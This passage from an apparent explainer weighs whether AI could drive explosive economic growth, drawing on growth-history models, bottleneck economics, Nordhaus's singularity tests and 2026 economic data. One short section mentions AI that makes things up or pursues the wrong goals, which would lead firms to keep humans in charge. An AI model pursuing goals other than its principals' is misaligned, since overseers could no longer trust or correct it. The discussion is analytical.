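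A second test compares isolated regions rather than growth rates. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's density was similar to Australia's, but its people lacked the boomerang, fire-making and stone tools with handles. Flinders Island's last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after losing contact. If chance alone determined how the four regions still inhabited ranked by technology, Kremer puts the odds of that ranking matching their order of size at 1 in 24. This is decent evidence that isolation and small populations hold technology back. But the regions also differed in climate and in domesticable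 plants and animals, and four or five cases are too few to separate these influences.

### How richer families broke the loop

Davidson describes the process as a feedback loop, in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people and more people to more ideas. He dates its end to around 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. This change, known as the demographic transition, has since spread across the world, and average births per woman fell from about 5 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s. One common explanation is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

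After that, extra output could still go into more machines and more research, but it no longer produced more people. Davidson argues that machines and research alone did not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating. It settled at a rate where a growing number of researchers just made up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. This account explains both the acceleration before about 1900 and the steady growth since. It also explains why AI might matter so much, because automation would allow extra output to be turned into more workers again, in the form of machines.

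If the account is right, history supports the mechanism but is little guide to its future speed. The old feedback loop could run only as fast as families raised children, and one that runs through factories and data centres could be much faster.

The steady part of the record is hard to explain. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), Roodman points out that standard models produce constant growth only if economists assume that something outside the model grows at a constant rate. Population is the natural candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s while growth in income per person hardly changed. Roodman therefore can't rule out that the last two centuries were a temporary departure from acceleration, or the start of a slowdown. Davidson also takes a slowdown seriously, because if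 AI doesn't replace researchers and population growth keeps falling, the number of researchers will grow more slowly and so will income.

### A smooth curve or a few jumps?

Population became a poor measure of the economy once people started getting richer, so later studies used world output. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), modelled two million years of world output as a series of periods, each with its own steady growth rate. In the version he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. That version had an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004.

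Each new period grew between 100 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double about every two weeks. But this estimate depends heavily on the choice of model. Hanson also tried a version with four periods, which fitted almost as well, and the same reasoning then gave doubling times between 18 days and four years. The preferred version also requires industry to reach a growth rate of about 12 percent a year, which the world economy has never come near. Its two estimated dates for the next jump, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century.

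Roodman added random shocks to the hyperbolic equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention at one date affects all later growth. He fitted it to world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated $s$ at 0.55. In the fitted model, starting from 2019 output, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never becomes infinite in the model is about 1 in $10^{69}$. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson reports that the model gives an even chance of 30 percent growth by 2043.

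These odds assume that the equation is right, but Roodman's own checks show that it leaves a lot out. When he fitted the model only to data before 1820, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's predictions. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after he added the preceding data points. These three results suggest that the industrial revolution was a break with the past rather than random variation around a smooth curve.

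Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the result to mean that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as boom. In one simulation, he let production use up natural resources. As the explosion approached, resources ran down and output fell to zero.

### How much of the record is guesswork?

The case for a smooth growth curve depends on the quality of the ancient data. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the datasets, including recent archaeological ones, and found very little support for hyperbolic growth before the industrial revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel concluded that a single rise in growth around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at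 least as well as a long-standing law of hyperbolic growth.

The older population estimates are less reliable. Roodman traced the usual figure of one million people in 300,000 BCE to an assumed density of 0.012 people per square kilometre, multiplied by an estimate of the inhabited area. Hanson used another scholar's estimate of half a million for an even earlier date. That estimate was calculated in a similar way and seems to contain an arithmetic error, since the stated area and density multiply to 9.65 million. Agreement between sources is only weak support for the estimates, because authors often copied or adjusted one another's figures. The economic historian Brad DeLong, whose output series Hanson used, gave the same warning in a paper posted by Equitable Growth.

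Errors in early population estimates can change whether growth appears to have accelerated. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. These figures imply that growth rose from about 0.04 percent a year in the first period to 0.06 percent in the second. If the population in the year 1 was actually 255 million, one and a half times the estimate, growth instead fell slightly, from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. One widely used database puts the uncertainty for that year at 75 percent either way.

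Defenders of the curve have some good replies. When Roodman multiplied or divided his oldest figures by 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates, the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This test moves all the figures in the same direction, so it doesn't cover errors that vary from one date to the next. Commenting on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data before 1500 might be too noisy to use. But he argued that discarding them mostly leaves people with their prior views, and that a smooth curve was more likely to begin with because it has fewer adjustable numbers. The curve also fits the more reliable data after 1500, when growth rose continuously, far better than three periods of steady growth do.

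Roodman's reply to *Does economic history point toward a singularity* adds that Garfinkel mostly tested whether $s$ equals 1, although any value above zero is enough for a singularity. Garfinkel's best guess among the alternatives to a hyperbola is that premodern growth was irregular, with a rough upper limit in each era. That is hard to test, but it may be closest to what historians would expect.

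The economist Thomas Philippon estimates that US productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses his work to argue against forecasts of explosive growth. The yearly amount has jumped only once in 130 years, around 1930, after the spread of electricity. British data show two earlier jumps, in the late seventeenth century and around 1830. If this is right, growth of 2 percent a year will fall to 1 percent by the time productivity has doubled, unless another major technology raises the yearly amount. The Foundation expects AI to do that, perhaps dramatically, but finds sustained growth of 30 percent a year hard to imagine.

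### The acceleration that didn't come

The stronger evidence against the curve comes from recent, reliable data. By the formula above, an economy with $s = 0.55$ whose output reaches infinity in 2047 should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7 percent a year. Roodman finds that since 1960 output has moved steadily lower within the range his model predicts. A reader's comment on the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the growth rate fell by almost half over the last four doublings of world output. With $s = 0.55$, it should have risen more than fourfold.

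As growth has fallen short, the predicted date has moved.

| Fit | Data up to | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, population | 1958 | 2026 |
| Roodman, population | 2019 | 2175 |
| Roodman, world output | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, world output | 2019 | 2047 |

The last two rows use the same method. Adding nineteen years of data moved the predicted date sixteen years later, so the gap between the end of the data and the predicted explosion shrank by only three years.

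Davidson and Kremer can explain the shortfall, since their theory says acceleration should stop once richer people have fewer children. But anyone who accepts this explanation has to give up 2047 as a forecast, because the date depends on the old feedback loop still running. This leaves only the conditional claim that growth would accelerate again if machines took the place of the missing people.

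The American record is evidence against a looser version of the argument, that any sufficiently important technology speeds up growth. Since 1870 the United States has adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine and computers. Each changed daily life and work, yet growth in income per person stayed near 2 percent a year, with the Great Depression as the only real interruption. Perhaps it takes a steady supply of inventions this large just to keep growth from falling. AI could easily be the next one, and it might keep growth near 2 percent until 2100 without raising it.

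This objection does not defeat Davidson's argument, because the argument requires AI that can substitute very effectively for people in both production and research, which none of the earlier technologies could do. The record since 1870 is therefore good evidence about AI that takes over some tasks, but much weaker evidence about AI that takes over nearly all of them. We can't tell early on from growth rates alone which kind is arriving, but the economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests that look for the change in other modern data.

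### The fastest growth so far

The catch-up growth of East Asian economies is the fastest sustained growth on record. China's output grew by roughly 10 percent a year for three decades after its reforms began in 1978, enough to multiply it about seventeenfold. These cases show that a large society can build factories, move workers and reorganise itself at that pace for a generation.

The record of catch-up economies also gives reason to doubt that 30 percent annual growth is possible. These economies could buy or copy existing technology, had many farm workers to move into industry, and invested heavily. Even so, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, none came close to doubling every two or three years, as growth of 30 percent would require. Japan's growth slowed once it approached the technological frontier. But all these economies depended on a limited supply of workers,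 so their record doesn't set a maximum for an economy that can build machines to do the work.

### What one or two accelerations can support

Economic growth has clearly accelerated at most twice, in the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and the data for the first are poor. The odds this record implies for a third acceleration depend heavily on how a forecaster counts.

There have been two accelerations in the last 12,000 years, or one every 6,000 years on average, which suggests a chance of less than 2 percent in the next hundred years. But a large economy produces more in a century than a small one, so it may be better to count doublings of output. By Hanson's figures, output has doubled about 26 times since hunting began, and growth has accelerated twice in that time. At 3 percent growth, output would double a little over four times in the next century, which raises the chance of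 another acceleration to nearly 30 percent. The historical record doesn't show which method is right. Neither calculation uses any information about AI or shows that the next acceleration would reach 30 percent growth.

Economists who forecast growth have mostly used the short record. In a survey that Davidson cites, all the experts thought it 90 percent likely that average growth in income per person up to 2100 would be below 5 percent a year, and their mean forecast was 2.1 percent. They were given growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but no information about earlier accelerations or advanced AI. The survey had no questions about explosive growth, and the participants rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

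Davidson would rely mainly on the steady record for the near future, because its data are recent and good, and give the long record more weight for later decades. He considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible by 2100. Roodman argues that giving his curve even a small weight, without accepting it outright, changes the odds of extreme outcomes. A forecaster who gave the curve a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise expected ordinary growth, would put the chance of an explosion this century at nearly 10 percent. Whether the weight should be 10 percent or 1 percent depends mostly on whether AI can replace labour broadly enough to restart the loop.

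## What could keep growth slow even if AI becomes very capable?

Growth could stay far below 30 percent a year even if AI took over most of the world's work, because the remaining work can hold back everything else. A property developer who got architects, lawyers and accountants for free would still have to pay for bricklayers and land. Economists call such a scarce task or input a bottleneck or weak link.

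How much a bottleneck matters depends on how easily one task can replace another, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$). When $\sigma$ is 0, tasks have to come in fixed proportions, just as extra wheels are no use to a bicycle maker with only one frame. When $\sigma$ is 1, as in the standard production function $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, enough of one input can make up for almost any shortage of another. When $\sigma$ is below 1, even unlimited amounts of some tasks produce only limited output if the amounts of the other tasks are fixed.

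### How far partial automation can raise output

Suppose production consists of many equally important tasks, and $x_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. Output is

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 x_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Before automation, firms spread their workforce $L$ evenly over the tasks, so every $x_i$ equals $L$ and output is $AL$. AI then makes a share $s$ of the tasks free. With $\sigma$ below 1, the exponent inside the integral is negative, so an unlimited $x_i$ adds zero to the integral. In other words, these tasks no longer hold anything back. The workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets $L/(1-s)$:

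$$Y = A\left((1-s)\left(\frac{L}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = AL\,(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Output therefore rises by a factor of $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$ and then stops, however good AI becomes at the tasks it already does.

If AI makes half of all tasks free, output quadruples at $\sigma = 0.5$. As $\sigma$ approaches 0, output only doubles, and the whole gain comes from having twice as many people on each remaining task. Over 15 years, output grows about 9.7 percent a year if it quadruples and 4.7 percent if it doubles, before adding growth from other sources.

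| Share of tasks made free | Rise in output, $\sigma$ near 0 | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 4-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 7.2-fold | 16-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 27-fold | 100-fold |
| 95% | 20-fold | 72-fold | 400-fold |

The last tasks to be automated each matter more than the first. Going from 90 to 95 percent of tasks automated multiplies output by as much as automating the first half did, because both steps halve the share of tasks left for people. Growth of 30 percent a year for 15 years multiplies output by 51. For this effect alone to produce that increase, AI would have to make 86 percent of tasks free if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0.5, and 94 percent if it is 0.3.

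Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula to argue for explosive growth. If people still had to do a tenth of all tasks and $\sigma$ were 0.5, output could rise a hundredfold. Over 17 or 18 years, that would be growth of 30 percent a year. But they admit that real AI would not be free. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computers could simulate at most 100 million workers, fewer than work in the United States. If AI could only multiply the effort going into each task by ten, even full automation would raise output only tenfold.

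### Baumol's cost disease

Bottlenecks of this kind have long shaped growth. The economist William Baumol described the effect in the 1960s. Productivity rises quickly in some industries, such as manufacturing, and slowly in others, such as child care. Child care wages still have to keep up with factory wages, or nobody would do the job. Child care therefore becomes more expensive relative to factory goods and takes up a growing share of spending.

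The Foundation for American Innovation gives the example of baristas in Washington, who earned about $17 an hour in 2023, while the average wage in India was $2 to $3. Pouring coffee takes about the same skill in both places. The American wage is higher because the rest of the economy is more productive, so baristas have better-paid alternatives and customers can afford to pay them.

Cost disease slows growth because an economy's growth rate is an average over its industries, weighted by what people spend on each. Suppose half of all workers make goods and half provide services, people want the two in fixed proportions, and productivity rises by 10 percent a year in goods but never in services. The economy at first grows by about 5 percent a year. After 24 years, each unit of goods takes a tenth of the labour it used to, so only 9 percent of workers make goods and growth has fallen below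 1 percent. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this to AI and suggest that growth may depend less on what machines do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

Computers are an example. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. A $\sigma$ below 1 would produce this pattern, since computing became cheaper faster than firms found new uses for it.

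### What past automation implies

The figures on computers come from *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, in which the economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure how much weak links have slowed growth so far. They used official US data on output, labour and capital for private business from 1950 to 2023, and for five industries. No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one by each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of all tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

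Machines also improved at a given task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. But if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only upgraded the machines they already had, later growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would have been 87 percent lower.

Jones and Tonetti assume a $\sigma$ of 0.3. At that value, if machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the economy grows about 2.4 percent a year, roughly the historical rate. For automation to produce 30 percent growth, machines would have to take over about 17 percent of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the past rate. Even in the computer industry, which automated fastest, the rate was only 4.2 percent.

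They simulate a future economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and incomes become infinite by about 2060. Jones (2026) presented a newer version in May, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in which growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent by 2040.

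These results depend on whether machines can eventually do every task. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. In their slow case, it would take about 75 years to tell from growth figures whether machines will eventually do every task.

This work has two weak points. The first is the chatbot's estimate of past automation. If the true rate was half as high, the measured advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The second is the value of $\sigma$. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 from a review of how easily firms substitute capital for labour, and argue that the figure for individual tasks should be no higher. Erdil and Besiroglu use a different review, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. With 90 percent of tasks automated,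 the ceiling on output is a 27-fold rise if $\sigma$ is 0.3 and a more than 2,000-fold rise if it is 0.7. All these estimates come from economies in which machines could do much less than the forecasts assume, so the evidence doesn't settle which value to use.

The gain from AI also depends on whether workers can change jobs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making all cognitive work free, which they take to be about a third of the economy by value, would raise GDP by only 18 percent. In that calculation, displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into physical work and doubled the labour available there, the same equation with $\sigma = 0.3$ would give a rise of 48 percent. Even that rise, spread over 15 years, is only 2.6 percent a year.

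If general-purpose robots could do all the physical work too, labour would stop being a bottleneck and the economy would approach the $Y = AK$ model, in which investment alone can sustain growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts such robots by around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post reads Jones's slow case as implying that they arrive in the 2040s or later, and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones to this difference in dates. The prediction assumes that rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones, which is the least certain step in the argument.

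Jones also takes faster scenarios seriously. He co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), whose extreme scenario has growth of 15 percent a year by 2030.

### How quickly can AI spread?

Moll and Imas argue that growth above 10 percent within the next 10 to 15 years would require five things at once. AI would have to automate the whole economy quickly, cause no destructive cyber incidents, and automate research so well that technology improves explosively. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and there would have to be both buyers for the output and firms willing to invest.

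The slow spread of earlier technologies is a good reason to doubt that automation will spread quickly. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but steam remained the larger source of power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Electric lighting and personal computers each took 30 years to reach half of all households. AI can spread faster because people can use it on devices they already own, but hospitals and building sites still have to reorganise around it.

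Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition takes 30 to 40 years from AI's first noticeable effect on the economy to full automation. That could be too slow for explosive growth. If full automation raised output 10,000-fold over 35 years, growth would average 30 percent a year. If it raised output a hundredfold, growth would average only 14 percent. Even with a steady pace of automation, growth would probably be slow at first and very fast near the end, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

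Regulation could also slow growth. Governments could restrict the training of large models, require human supervision in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold for decades, because countries that allowed AI would gain so much money and military power. Britain tried to stop other countries from copying its industrial machinery by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s.

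Strict rules in most of the world might only delay explosive growth if a few countries don't adopt them. Suppose countries with 5 percent of world output let AI do everything and grow by 50 percent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. World growth would pass 30 percent after about nine years, provided the fast-growing countries could get enough chips, energy and materials. But rules that reserve certain jobs for people may last longer than limits on AI development, since a country can require human judges without any international agreement.

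### Will people keep buying what AI makes cheap?

Fast growth in one industry raises total growth only if people spend a lot on its products. Moll and Imas list several things that could shift spending elsewhere, including "messy jobs", goods that people value because a person made them, and scarce physical inputs.

Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* explains that AI could automate most of an analyst's or programmer's tasks without eliminating the job, because these jobs are messy, meaning that their tasks are hard to separate from the rest of the work. Radiology is the best-known case. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because, as Jones points out, they do more than read scans.

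People may also want some things only from other people. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the same may be true of therapists and teachers, and guess that such preferences cover 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks. They also try a less favourable case, in which people insist on human work for a quarter of all tasks and $\sigma$ is only a third. Output can still rise eightfold. They say this would produce explosive growth if it happened in less than a decade. At a steady pace, though, it would have to happen within eight years, because an eightfold rise over ten years is growth of 23 percent a year.

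Growth could also stay slow if people feel they have enough. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that a rich collector can own far more cars than most people but still has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that bringing everyone up to the living standards of their country's wealthiest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude, without any new products.

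New products would raise the limit further if people were happy to buy them instead of the scarce things. Jones and Tonetti leave this possibility out of their model. They treat every invention as a better way to do an existing task, because a new essential task would only add another weak link to an economy full of them. This is reasonable for tractors, but less so for video games, which gave people something new to spend money on.

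Land and energy are harder to replace. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use. Towns and buildings cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Even if land use had to grow in proportion to output, output could rise more than 60-fold, which would take about 16 years at 30 percent annual growth.

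These figures show how much land and energy exist, but not how fast people can put them to use. If energy use had to rise as fast as output, explosive growth would require doubling the world's energy supply every 2.6 years. The best precedent Erdil and Besiroglu offer is China, whose growth reached about 15 percent in its best years. They think AI could help double that pace. Based on history, they also roughly estimate a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold, but they put the chance that it blocks explosive growth substantially lower.

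### Who would buy the output?

If machines replace workers, most income may go to people who own machines rather than to people who earn wages. The owners might spend it on more machines. This spending counts towards GDP, so output can grow this way for a while, but firms invest because they expect to eventually sell something to consumers. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation would raise investment's share of output, and that the shrinking consumer market could then fail to reward AI innovation.

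Consumer spending can grow even as its share of output falls. If output rose 51-fold over 15 years while consumer spending fell from 75 to 25 percent of it, consumers would still buy 17 times as much as before. Weak demand is a greater danger early on, when workers have lost their wages and the new income has not yet reached people who will spend it. The Foundation for American Innovation raises this concern but notes that governments and central banks can support spending during a temporary shortfall. Weak demand therefore seems more likely to cause delays and recessions than to limit growth permanently.

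### Attacks and unreliable AI

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but can bring the harms sooner, because damaging a single link can do great harm. For example, someone could hack the financial system with an AI that programs better than any human. In the task equation, with $\sigma = 0.3$ and workers staying in their jobs, making 5 percent of tasks free raises output by about 2 percent, while halving the output of the same tasks lowers it by about 8 percent.

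One such attack would not prevent explosive growth, since an economy growing by 30 percent a year makes up an 8 percent loss in under four months. Repeated attacks could prevent it, especially if they made firms and governments unwilling to give AI control of important systems.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that if AI makes things up or pursues the wrong goals, firms would keep people in charge of key decisions, and human judgement would become the bottleneck. They think this bottleneck could quite plausibly block explosive growth if it left a quarter of all tasks to people and $\sigma$ was about a third. They consider such a large share unlikely, but less implausible here than under the other objections they examine.

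### Does AI have to automate research too?

Research can also be held back by steps that AI can't speed up. If a project spends half its time on analysis and half on experiments, an AI that did the analysis instantly would only double the project's speed. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in biology in ten years requires a tenfold gain, so experiments and other steps that AI can't shorten or run in parallel could take up at most a tenth of the time a project takes now. Clinical trials make that hard, because doctors have to wait to see whether patients get better.

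Moll and Imas treat explosive technological progress as necessary for double-digit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu disagree. In their model, cheap enough machines would produce 30 percent growth even if technology stood still, so slow research would prevent explosive growth only if such machines stayed expensive or couldn't do enough of the work. But making capable robots that cheap would take a lot of research, so slow research could be what keeps them too expensive or too limited.

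### A bet on 15 percent growth

Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 against explosive growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have bet $60,000 on it. Imas is not part of the bet. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

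At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. The two sides' actual estimates of that chance could be far above and far below 20 percent. The bet also covers only part of the dispute. Growth of 12 percent a year would contradict Moll and Imas's essay, but Moll would still win the bet. Ordinary growth through 2033 would also be weak evidence about the 2040s.

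### Delay or ceiling?

Some of these obstacles only delay explosive growth, while others could prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu rate how likely each of nine objections is to block explosive growth if AI can do most human work.

| Objection | What it would mainly affect | Chance of blocking explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Timing, or the ceiling if it lasts | Unlikely |
| Land, energy and slow investment | Timing first, the ceiling later | Unlikely |
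| Some tasks take much longer to automate | Timing | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | The ceiling, until someone fixes it | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | Timing and the growth rate | Very unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the gains | Measurement only | Unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods | The ceiling | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Neither, as it is an argument from precedent | Very unlikely |
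| Physical limits such as the speed of light | The ceiling, in the distant future | Very unlikely |

Even if each obstacle is unlikely to block explosive growth, at least one of them may well do so. If each of the nine obstacles had a 10 percent chance of blocking it, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one would is 61 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the chances are not independent. If large numbers of capable AIs turn out to be very good at solving problems, they will probably find ways around many bottlenecks at once, and if they turn out not to be, many bottlenecks will remain. This correlation makes it less likely that at least one obstacle blocks growth. It also weakens the case that Moll and Imas's five conditions are improbable in combination. If AI can do most or all work, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50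 percent, and they consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low.

If explosive growth were delayed by 30 years, Moll and Imas would be right about the next 10 to 15 years, but there would still be time for it before 2100. Even if everyone agreed on dates, they could still disagree about the ceiling on output, which depends on how much work will always need people and how easily buyers can do without that work. If people still had to do a quarter of all tasks and $\sigma$ were 0.3, output could rise at most about sevenfold, which is enough for growth of 14 percent a year over 15 years but not 30 percent.

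## What do current economic figures and forecasts show?

If machines began to replace labour broadly enough to cause explosive growth, other economic statistics should change before growth reaches 30 percent a year. Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, worked out which ones to watch in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; final version 2021). He applied six tests to US data, most of it ending between 2012 and 2015.

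### Nordhaus's six tests

The tests come from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" (computers, software and similar assets that improve quickly). Growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. If it is above 1, firms keep shifting production to the input that improves, until information capital produces nearly everything, including more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, labour limits growth.

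In one simulation, Nordhaus set the elasticity at 1.25 and let information capital improve by 10 percent a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. It passed 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passed about 80 percent. To estimate when a singularity could actually happen, he extended current trends until capital's share reached that level.

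| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Close to 1, and he could not tell which side | None |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | None |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent | Up by about half a point a year since 2000 | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
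| The capital stock grows ever faster than output | It had fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 | None |
| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Rising, mainly because of intellectual property such as software | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity speeds up outside the technology industry, revealing gains that statistics miss | No broad acceleration | None |

Nordhaus also looked for Baumol's cost disease in data on 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. He found only a small effect, which lowered growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Communications and information services were an exception, since their prices fell while their share of spending rose.

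Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* lists two further tests, the price of capital goods and the growth of wages. Capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing. Wage growth is a test because in Nordhaus's model the economy grows so fast that wages rise rapidly even though workers receive a shrinking share of income. In year 80 of the simulation, wages grow by 200 percent a year.

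The test results deserve more weight than the dates. Nordhaus got the dates by extending straight lines, but in his own model the path to a singularity is a curve that steepens, so a straight line through its early part gives a date that is too late. One commenter on the forum post accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity, but objected that they rely on a fairly small amount of short-term data and a very specific picture of how technology would change.

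### The same tests in 2026

Two of the tests can be repeated with recent figures. Productivity growth has still not accelerated. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts total factor productivity growth at 0.97 percent a year over the five years to 2025, almost exactly the rate Nordhaus found for 2000 to 2014. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in US businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, at the low end of the range for the past two years.

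Capital's share is still rising. Pay and benefits for employees made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income earned from producing GDP, in the third quarter. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This is what Nordhaus's test looks for, but the pace matters more than the record. If the share fell by half a point a year, it would take about 60 years to reach 20 percent. Nordhaus also warned that economists did not understand why capital's share was rising, and that some of the rise might come from housing or from errors in measurement. (Estimates of labour's share range from about 50 to 60 percent, depending partly on how statisticians treat the self-employed, so only changes within one measure mean much.)

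The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November. This means output rose by about 1.1 percent in three months, a pace that would add up to 4.3 percent over a year. Growth averaged 2.4 percent over the five years to 2025. But the economy grew by 4.7 percent in 1999, during the dot-com boom, and explosive growth did not follow.

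Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of the work in the US economy and that people used it for about 10 percent of that work, or 1.4 percent of all work. Trials and reports from leading firms suggest that AI raises productivity by 35 to 57 percent where it is used. Since labour receives about 60 percent of income, AI should so far have raised overall productivity by 0.25 to 0.4 percent. Spread over two years or more, an increase that small would be very hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The flat productivity figures are therefore good evidence that AI has not transformed the economy yet, but weak evidence about whether it will.

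### Data centres raise GDP before they raise productivity

GDP adds up spending on consumption, investment, government services and exports, then subtracts imports. A data centre counts as investment while builders are still working on it. Output per hour may hardly change at this stage, because an electrician produces roughly as much in an hour at a data centre as at a warehouse. Productivity rises later, if other firms use the computing power to produce more with the same staff.

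Subtracting imports reduces the early effect of data-centre spending on GDP. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre in the United States, including $60 million on chips and servers from abroad. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. The foreign chips add to American GDP once they are running and people pay for what they produce.

A construction boom also raises the growth rate only while construction's share of the economy is rising. If spending on data centres went from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, with the same 60 percent going on imports, it would add 0.4 percentage points to growth that year. If it then stayed at 2 percent of GDP, the boost would end. GDP does not subtract wear and tear, so replacing chips after a few years counts as output just as much as adding new ones.

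Axios attributed the upward revision of third-quarter growth to business investment driven by AI and to consumer spending. The 4.3 percent figure therefore partly reflects how much companies expect from AI, but it is very little evidence of whether AI can yet replace workers. A better early sign would be rapid productivity growth in industries that use AI but don't produce it, which is close to Nordhaus's sixth test.

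### What five groups of forecasters expect

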